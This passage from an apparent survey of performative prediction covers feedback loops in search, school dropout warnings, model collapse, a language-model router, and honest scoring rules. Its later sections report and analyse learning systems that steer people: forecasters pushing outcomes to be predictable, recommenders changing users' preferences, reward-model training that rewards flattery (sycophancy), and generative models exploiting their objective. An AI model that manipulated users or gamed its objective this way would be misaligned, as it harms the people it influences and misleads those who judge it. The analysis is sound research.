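| First result moves down two places | Over 60% |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| A shopping box appears | 23% (first result) |
| Advertisements and a shopping box appear | 44% (first result) |
| Both appear and the first result moves down one place | 66% |

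The last three rows cover only searches that produced a shopping box, about 3% of the total, so they rest on roughly 1,500 clicks. The volunteers may not be typical users, because the researchers recruited them personally. However, the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in British data, as part of its antitrust case over Google's treatment of rival shopping services.

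The experiment measures the immediate response to one update. Over months, users might trust a worse ranking less, and website owners might rewrite their pages to regain their position. The design leaves out such effects because it assumes that an altered page does not influence the same person's later searches. This assumption also limits how large a change researchers can test. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users reacted to the poorer results.

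In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. A system that ranked these results only by clicks would therefore tend to keep whichever one it had put first each time it was retrained, and several different rankings would be close to stable. The contraction theorem guarantees a single stable model when ρ is below 1, so it would not apply to such a system.

Clicks still contain information about quality. Google's usual first result received more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. A search engine that compares results at the same position can use this difference, which is a stable signal in the sense of Hardt's theorem. The experiment does not show how Google's ranking learns from clicks, so it cannot be used to estimate Google's feedback strength.

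### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted which pupils would finish high school on time. It labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk according to whether their predicted chance of graduating was above, near or below a cutoff of 78.5%. The state gave schools the predictions in the hope of preventing the dropouts the system forecast.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the regression discontinuity design described earlier to compare pupils within one percentage point of either side of a boundary between labels. The comparison covered districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

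| Change of label | Pupils near the boundary | Estimated change in graduation, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size, the study would have needed about 7,700 pupils near the upper boundary. If the 1,888 pupils came from the four cohorts with both predictions and outcomes, collecting 7,700 would take about 16 years, longer than the system existed.

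Even a precise estimate would not have explained the effect. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what support they provided. A small effect could therefore mean that the support did not work or that pupils never received it.

The study measures the response to one prediction, but we can use it to roughly estimate feedback across the state. If every predicted chance of graduating fell by one percentage point, about half of the pupils near each boundary would move to a higher-risk label. At the estimated effects, about 75 more of the roughly 215,000 pupils in the four year groups would graduate, an increase of 0.035 percentage points. Feedback from the labels would therefore be only 0.035 times the change in predictions, in the opposite direction.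 At the upper ends of both confidence intervals, it would be about 0.1 times the change.

The effect is much larger near a boundary. Among pupils within one point of the high-risk boundary, half would receive the new label and graduation would rise by 2.4 points, which is 2.4 times the change in predictions. A single measure of sensitivity must use the larger value to cover both cases, so it can make a system look far less stable than it is on average. Schools could also see the scores themselves, and this calculation leaves out any response to them.

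Wisconsin retrained its models every year, but a change to the predictions could first influence a new model only five years later. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21, for instance, was trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because the outcomes of later groups were not yet known. After first entering the training data, the effects of a change took another four years to reach all of it. In its 11 years, the system had time for at most two of these five-year cycles.

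### Whole systems, traffic and medicine

Trials that randomise whole schools measure the effect of a label together with the effects of staff training and changes in how a school works. Perdomo and colleagues describe two such trials of early warning systems. In 2014, the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states, and about half of the schools introduced a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions. Neither trial lasted long enough to show an effect on whether the younger pupils eventually graduated, or on models trained on their outcomes.

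Traffic provides better evidence on the effect of a whole policy. Google's city-wide routing experiment compared two fixed policies and raised speeds on the targeted segments by about 2%. It did not test what happens when the algorithm learns from the traffic it has changed.

For medicine and credit, the review by Fybish and Susnjak explains how feedback arises but gives no comparable effect sizes. A prediction that a patient will return to hospital can lead to extra care that prevents the return. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies. The hospital's records then make the model look accurate, even if the patient would have survived with treatment. More records of the same kind cannot reveal the error, because they contain no similar patients whose treatment continued.

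| Evidence | What varied | Response it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The arrangement of one results page | Immediate response to one update |
| Wisconsin labels | One pupil's risk label | Response to one prediction |
| Trials in schools | Whether a school used a warning system | Response to a whole system over one or two years |
| Google's routing | The algorithm for a whole city | Response to a whole policy |

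None of these experiments followed the response through repeated retraining.

### Language models trained on generated text

Language models create a feedback loop when text they generate enters the training data of later models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found that models degenerate when they repeatedly learn from generated text, an effect known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the real data and adding generated text to it prevents collapse. The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of assembling the training data.

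Suppose that a rare word should follow a certain phrase 1% of the time. Each new model is trained on 100 continuations from the previous model and copies their frequencies. The chance that the first sample doesn't contain the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a model never produces the word, no later model can learn it. Repeating the process eventually leaves only one possible continuation.

Now suppose the training data start with n real continuations and each round adds n generated ones without discarding anything. The first addition makes up half of the data, the second a third and the third a quarter, so each new sampling error has less influence than the last. Compared with the variance from the initial real sample, the total variance is at most

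1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

The standard error therefore never exceeds 1.28 times its initial value, however many rounds follow.

Hardt analysed what happens if each round also includes new real text. Let P* be the probabilities of the next word in real text, Pₜ those of the current model, and λ the share of generated text in the next training set. With unlimited data, the next model is

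Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

Each round multiplies the model's distance from P* by λ. If 10% of the text is real, λ is 0.9 and the distance halves in about seven rounds. λ therefore acts as the feedback strength, and any fixed share of real text keeps it below 1.

The initial error still disappears if the real share shrinks slowly over time, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever. Hardt proved that the error disappears exactly when the shares add up to infinity.

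Keeping all earlier data makes the correction much slower. The table shows how many rounds it takes to halve an initial error if the initial pool is as large as each round's addition.

| Real share of each round's new text | Training on the new text only | Training on all text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 7 | about 1,500 |
| 1% | 69 | about 2 × 10³⁰ |

An accumulated pool thus preserves what a model has learned, including its mistakes. This is an advantage when the initial pool is real text, because there is little to correct. But if the initial pool already contains a bias, a small share of new real text will hardly remove it in any realistic number of rounds.

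The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the sampling errors that cause collapse. Under its formula, the model never changes when λ = 1. By the earlier formula for errors that carry over between rounds, sampling errors at λ = 0.9 would raise the long-run standard error to about 2.3 times that of a single real sample of the same size. A modest share of real text therefore prevents collapse in this simple model, but with less precision than training on real text alone.

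Real text must also remain independent of the models. Suppose people who write new text follow the model's probabilities half the time. If 10% of the training data is nominally real, only 5% then follows P*, and halving an error takes 14 rounds instead of seven. Hardt proves results about this kind of loop but does not measure λ for any commercial language model.

### A router that learns from its own choices

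Gao and colleagues studied a language-model system through repeated retraining. The language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed fixed, while a router with five parameters learned whether to send each question to a fast mode or a slow one. The fast mode answered directly, while the slow mode reasoned before answering mathematics questions and took a majority vote over five answers to common-sense questions.

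The router began with an equal chance of choosing either mode. Each round then had three steps:

1. The experiment drew 10,000 questions. For each one, the router chose a mode for five separate attempts.
2. Each attempt scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, minus 0.1 per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) it generated.
3. The mode of the best attempt became the correct choice for that question in the router's next training set. Questions counted for more if one mode had done much better than the other.

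The loop exists because a mode can win only if the router tries it. The experiment used 19,254 questions and drew answers from a stored set of ten per question and mode. It therefore measures repeated retraining, but only on fixed questions and answers, with no users who could react.

| Questions | Slow mode's share at the stable point | Average score at the start | Average score at the stable point | Average score if always slow |
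|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.5% | 0.413 | 0.452 | 0.713 |
| Common sense | 50.2% | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.571 |
| All | 53.0% | 0.483 | 0.500 | 0.634 |

The router improved and easily reached a stable point, but it missed most of the gain that the best available policy would have given. The slow mode was much better at mathematics, yet the router chose it for only 56.5% of those questions. An exploration rule capped use of the slow mode at 90%, but using it that often for all questions would still have scored about 0.604. The gap is probably due to the penalty on large parameters, which kept the router close to an even split.

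Near the stable point, the measured feedback strength was 0.066, so each round reduced a small error to about a fifteenth of its size. This figure describes the whole training procedure, including the penalty, which weakens feedback by increasing curvature, so it doesn't show that language-model routers in general have weak feedback. Even with feedback this weak, retraining affected how often the confidence regions contained the stable point. Regions around a router fitted once contained it in 84.9% of 10,000 runs, below the intended 95%, compared with 98.6% after 55 rounds.

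### Comparing the measurements with the theory

Most convergence theorems exclude jumps in the response, but a ranking or a cutoff can make an individual's response jump. The total response can still be smooth if the people near a boundary are a small and varied part of the population, as the Wisconsin calculation suggests. A theorem can use this smoothness only if it states its condition for the population as a whole.

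The theorems also require an upper limit on sensitivity over all permitted models, but an experiment with a few models can only supply a lower limit. The search experiment shows that some rearrangements move at least 19% of clicks away from the first result, but others might move more. A proven upper limit can also be much higher than the measured strength. For the router, Gao and colleagues waited 55 rounds because their proven limit on feedback guaranteed sufficient accuracy only then, but the measured strength of 0.066 suggests that three or four rounds would have been enough.

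The time needed to observe a deployment's effect varies widely between systems. A search engine can vary its results with every query and see the clicks within seconds, whereas in Wisconsin it took at least five years to get information about a new model's effect. At five years per round, reducing an error to 1% of its initial size would take 220 years (44 rounds) with a feedback strength of 0.9, and about ten years (two rounds) with a feedback strength of 0.035. Methods that need hundreds of deployments may therefore suit a search engine, but they are useless for a school system unless the operator can try many variants at the same time.

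### How much of the evidence comes from simulated responses

Many researchers test their algorithms on responses that they programmed themselves. Fybish and Susnjak started from 724 search results and reviewed 84 works, mostly published before mid-2025. They conclude that many of the proposed algorithms have been tried only on theoretical models or synthetic data, but they do not say how many. They call for studies that compare algorithms in real applications. Their search relied on the term "performative prediction", so it would miss field studies in economics or medicine that use other names.

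The credit and spam experiments in earlier sections started from real records but used a formula to simulate how borrowers or spammers would change them. In the tests of SPRINT-SVRG, for example, the researchers set the strength of the response to values between 0.01 and 80. Such tests help find failures by showing how an algorithm behaves at each strength, but they don't show which strengths occur in practice. Real records help with that only if they include responses to a deployed model.

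A comparison between algorithms can also depend on the formula chosen for the simulated response, since an algorithm that assumes a linear response will do well in a simulator with a linear response. Chen and Hanasusanto partly avoided this problem in their supermarket experiment by fitting the demand model to real sales, but the learner still faced exactly the kind of demand that the model allowed.

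### What a field study would need

To measure feedback strength directly, an operator would have to deploy at least two models and observe how each affects retraining. A simple design has four steps:

1. Deploy models θ and θ′ in two randomly chosen sets of schools, cities or other units that hardly affect one another.
2. Wait until people have responded and the outcomes are known.
3. Run the same training procedure separately on the data from each set.
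4. Divide the distance between the two newly trained models by the distance between θ and θ′.

Outside drift largely cancels out in this comparison, which measures the feedback strength between two particular models. Comparing more pairs of models, some close together and some far apart, would show whether the response is curved or has jumps. To observe repeated retraining, the operator would have to continue for several rounds and train each set's models only on that set's data.

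Sampling noise will make the two new models differ slightly even without any response. Suppose the outcome occurs 90% of the time, as graduation does in Wisconsin, and the study compares only average predictions. If the predictions of θ and θ′ differ by 10 percentage points on average, measuring feedback with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 7,200 people per set. If they differ by 2 points, it takes 180,000. People in the same school or city also tend to have similar outcomes, so the study needs more people than this. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.05 between pupils in the same school, the 7,200 rises to about 43,000.

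The operator also needs complete records of the model version, the prediction, the action that followed and the outcome. Without a record of the action, researchers cannot tell a weak response from a failure to use the predictions. Fybish and Susnjak describe hold-out sets, in which some people receive standard care whatever the model predicts. These show what would happen without the model, but withholding a helpful prediction may be unethical, especially in medicine. Another method deliberately misclassifies some cases to distinguish the model's effect from outside drift, and it raises similar concerns.

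Varying a cutoff can measure a label's effect without giving anyone a false prediction. Wisconsin could have kept its high-risk cutoff of 78.5% in a random half of its schools and used 75% in the others. All pupils would have received unaltered scores, but the labels of those between the two cutoffs would have depended on their school. At the density of pupils in the existing study, about 3,300 would have fallen in this range over four years. Comparing them across the two groups of schools would have given a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, before allowing for similarities within schools. The existing study's standard error was 3.5 points.

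## When does optimisation become steering, and can it be prevented?

Optimisation becomes steering when a learner lowers its loss by changing people or their circumstances instead of predicting them better. Training a learner only to fit the data it already has removes the direct incentive to steer, but the incentive can return if the operator tunes or selects models by their results after release. Even without this incentive, a learner still influences people.

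### Better fit or a changed population

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into these two parts. If φ is the current model and θ a new one, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning reduces the first term, and steering reduces the bracketed term. When the platform in the promotion example moves from the stable level of 4/3 to the optimum of 2, the first term is 0.222 higher than the old loss and the bracketed term is −0.333, so the whole gain of 0.111 comes from steering. Any improvement on a stable model likewise comes entirely from steering.

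The formula treats welcome and unwelcome steering the same way. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the example of a video platform that wants to predict how long people will watch. The platform could learn what viewers like, but it could also reward creators for making more uniform videos or recommend addictive content.

They measure an operator's ability to steer by its *performative power*. Let z(u) be person u's current data and z_f(u) the data after the operator takes action f. Then

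P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Low power limits what steering can gain. Suppose an operator fits the best model to current data:

1. Deploying any model moves people's data by at most P on average, so it changes that model's loss by at most L_z·P, where L_z is the most that the loss changes per unit of change in the data.
2. The fitted model may therefore do worse after deployment than it did on current data, by at most L_z·P.
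3. The performative optimum may do better after deployment than on current data, again by at most L_z·P.

The fitted model is therefore at most 2L_z·P worse than the optimum. Hardt and colleagues prove a bound of 4L_z·P for a model fitted to data from an earlier deployment. If the platform at 4/3 can choose any promotion level from 1 to 2, P is 0.167 and L_z is 2, so the first bound is 0.67, six times the actual gain. An operator with high power can move people but may not profit from doing so.

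An outside investigator can find a lower limit on P by measuring the effect of a single action. Using the search-ordering experiment and assumed traffic shares, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate that Google could influence about 30% of visits to a competing shopping site.

Competition reduces each operator's power. Suppose C identical platforms share the customers in the promotion example equally, so each platform's promotion has 1/C of the total effect on demand. The equilibrium level is then 1/(1 − ε − ε/C). With ε = 0.25, this level is 2 for a monopoly, 1.6 for two platforms and 1.38 for ten, and it approaches the stable level of 4/3 as C grows. Hardt and colleagues prove the general version and note that colluding firms regain a monopoly's power. With many platforms, each has little reason to steer, but their combined promotion at about 4/3 still raises average demand from 1 to about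 1.33.

### What minimising performative risk does to people

In pure forecasting, steering usually means making people more predictable. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is the event's uncertainty, which is greatest at q = ½. A forecaster who can influence q can lower the total by pushing q towards 0 or 1, even if this increases the error.

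Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out the consequences when the response is linear. Let s be the probability without any influence, and let α, between −1 and 1, be the strength and direction of the feedback:

q − ½ = α(p − ½) + (1 − |α|)(s − ½).

α is positive for a drug that works better when patients believe in it, and negative for a road that fills up after an app predicts it will be clear. The table gives the formulas' results for s = 60%.

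| Forecaster | Forecast (α = 0.3) | Result (α = 0.3) | Forecast (α = −0.3) | Result (α = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits data from before any forecast | 60% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Stable | 60% | 60% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Performatively optimal | 67.5% | 62.3% | 54.4% | 55.7% |

With positive feedback, the optimal forecast overstates how well the drug works and makes it work slightly better. With negative feedback, a forecaster who ignores the response still influences the outcome, and moves it further from 60% than one who plans for the response.

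The drug's performance improves only as a side effect of the search for accuracy. At α = 0.5, the optimal forecast for the same drug is 100%, and 80% of patients recover. But if the drug would cure 40% of patients without the forecast's influence, the optimal forecast is 0%. The forecaster then halves the cure rate to 20%, because failure is easier to predict.

Fast updating can make this worse. Tsoy and colleagues found that if an app updates its forecasts before drivers can adapt, and feedback is strong and negative, the loss-minimising forecasts swing between extremes and send traffic back and forth between two roads. Their model covers only averages of yes-or-no outcomes, but they expect its results to carry over at least qualitatively to other weak responses, since any smooth response is roughly linear over a short range.

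### Can a better scoring rule keep forecasts honest?

Squared error rewards steering, so one remedy is to score forecasters differently. A *proper scoring rule* gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The classical theory assumes that forecasts do not affect events, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

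Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped the assumption. They call a forecast honest if it is correct once public, p = R(p). For squared error, the slope of the expected loss is

2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term is zero at an honest forecast. The second is zero only if the forecast is exactly ½ or a small change in it would have no effect on the outcome. Otherwise the forecaster can score better by moving the forecast slightly away from the honest one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class, the best forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

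With two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the dishonesty as small as desired. Suppose the penalty for a small misreport grows like e^(Kp) as the forecast p rises. The best forecast then differs from the true probability by R′(p)/K, which shrinks as K grows. But to keep the error within one percentage point when R′ can be as high as ½, K has to be 50, and the same small misreport is then penalised about 4,200 times as heavily near ⅔ as near ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. A human expert would earn almost nothing for accuracy in some ranges, and a model trained this way might predict poorly there.

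With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses of a given strength. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average straight-line distance between the best forecast under a quadratic score and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model has only two outcomes and includes audits.

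### Does aiming at stability remove the incentive?

Another remedy keeps the scoring rule but changes how the forecaster learns. If the forecaster treats the outcome as fixed when adjusting the forecast, the slope above loses its second term, leaving 2(p − R(p)), which is zero only at honest forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call this method a stop-gradient, after the software command that blocks part of a derivative. They show that under any strictly proper rule, the honest forecasts are exactly the performatively stable ones.

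Ordinary gradient training ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome, because it inserts the observed outcome into the score as a fixed number and differentiates with respect to the forecast. A reinforcement learner that tries different forecasts and compares their scores does account for this effect, so it tends towards the performative optimum. Whether a score rewards steering can therefore depend on the training method.

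A stable forecast can still determine what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The response is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. If the newspaper repeatedly publishes the probability that its last forecast produced, a first forecast of 59% leads down to 10%, while 61% leads up to 90%. The procedure itself does not aim at either result, but a small error in the first forecast can decide the fate of the bank, and so can whoever sets that forecast. Treutlein and Hudson add that a sophisticated forecaster might change the world in order to find a forecast that comes true.

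The incentive can also return through tuning. Suppose the platform in the promotion example retrains on the loss c·x²/2 − xz, which treats customers as fixed, and the operator chooses c. Retraining settles at x = 1/(c − 0.25), which equals the stable level of 4/3 when c = 1. If the operator tries several values of c and keeps the one with the highest profit after customers have responded, it will choose c = 0.75, giving x = 2. This is the performative optimum, even though no round of retraining accounts for the platform's influence on customers. An A/B test, in which a company releases several versions and keeps the best, has the same effect.

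### Testing for hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this problem in early experiments. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour however long it trained. They then tested whether changing the training method reveals a hidden incentive.

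One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. An agent that values only the current reward should therefore defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperating here represents giving up reward now to change the environment in a way that increases reward later.

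Agents trained by a simple gradient method almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning. An outer procedure trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly changing their learning rates. With large populations the agents often cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. An agent that had just cooperated started the next round in a better position, so it was more likely to score well and be copied.

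The failure also occurred without meta-learning. In three of five runs, an agent that estimated the value of each action ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, its estimate for each action came mostly from rounds that followed the same action. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article made its readers more interested in the topic, and users came back more often the more they liked the top article. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the users more, even when the two methods were compared at the same accuracy (above 60%). The simulated audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

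Their remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and selection at every step. Context swapping did not work well in the news recommender. It also needs separate copies of the environment, which an operator with one population of users does not have.

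The experiments used tiny learners in artificial worlds, and the recommender's effect on its users was built in. They show that a training procedure can reveal an incentive that the designer thought was absent, but not how often this happens in practice. More recent work studies language models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues, which showed how feedback from the world can encourage generative models to exploit their objective, causing harm that accuracy tests do not reveal.

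### Which preferences should count?

The difficulty is greater when a system learns from people's approval, because the system can change what they approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a decision process in which a person's reward function can change from step to step, partly in response to the system.

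In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender can expose a user to conspiracy theories. Each exposure is worth −100 under the user's original preferences, but the first one turns the user into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each is worth 100. If the system counts the user's preferences at each moment, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so influencing the user yields a net gain from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy can achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

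They compare eight objectives.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Can reward manipulation even within a single step |
| Those the person had at the start | Can prevent a genuine change of mind, or lead to a life the person comes to dislike |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
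| Those at each moment, with influence on preferences forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| All sets the person could come to have, none of which may fare worse than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

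Counting initial preferences can also encourage influence, although it seems the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Updating the reward model doesn't always help either. Once the system has turned someone into a conspiracy theorist, that person will ask for more conspiracy theories, and retraining will confirm the policy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

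A short planning horizon rules out slow manipulation, but it also leaves out long-term costs. For example, clickbait gets more clicks at first but erodes trust over time, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues apply the same analysis to language models. In standard training from human feedback, people judge an answer after reading it, which resembles counting final preferences. A model can therefore score well by flattering its judges, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Other researchers have documented such flattery, known as sycophancy, in language models. That fits the argument, but Carroll and colleagues did not test how much of it the training objective causes.

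We cannot tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. The numbers in the conspiracy example could equally describe someone who dreads exercise at first and later loves it. The last objective in the table avoids this judgement by requiring that every possible version of the person approve. Under that objective, the best choice in both cases is to do nothing, because any influence is a loss according to the person's original preferences.

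### Ignoring influence or planning it

The case for ignoring influence is strongest when accuracy is the only goal. A stable forecast is honest, and the learner can find it without knowing how people will respond. A performatively optimal forecast may mislead, and it pushes people towards whatever is easiest to predict, which is rarely anyone's goal. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences also has no incentive to preserve them, so it does not resist changes that come from good arguments.

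Carroll and colleagues, however, argue that a system still influences people when its designers leave that influence out of the model, and that influencing people is the purpose of education and therapy. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which works best when drivers react to it and the crashes it predicts don't happen.

To see what planned influence requires, suppose a public health warning makes people more careful, so that when the forecast probability of an outbreak is p, the actual probability is 0.6 − 0.4p.

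| Aim of the forecast | Forecast | Probability of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Lowest squared error | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Fewest outbreaks | 100% | 20% |

Optimising the forecast for accuracy hardly improves health, so the objective has to include preventing outbreaks. But if the forecast is the agency's only tool, the best choice under that objective is a false alarm. The response formula also assumes that people keep believing the forecasts, which is unlikely after several false alarms. An agency could avoid this conflict between accuracy and prevention by publishing an honest forecast and reducing the risk through other measures, such as a vaccination campaign, which the forecast should take into account.

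Separating the two tasks makes the influence visible and open to debate, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are good. The choice is easy for collisions and outbreaks, which almost everyone wants to avoid, and much harder for a recommender that shapes people's tastes. Treutlein and Hudson think the safest forecasters would predict only things they cannot influence. That rule would exclude traffic advice and dropout warnings, which are useful because people act on them.
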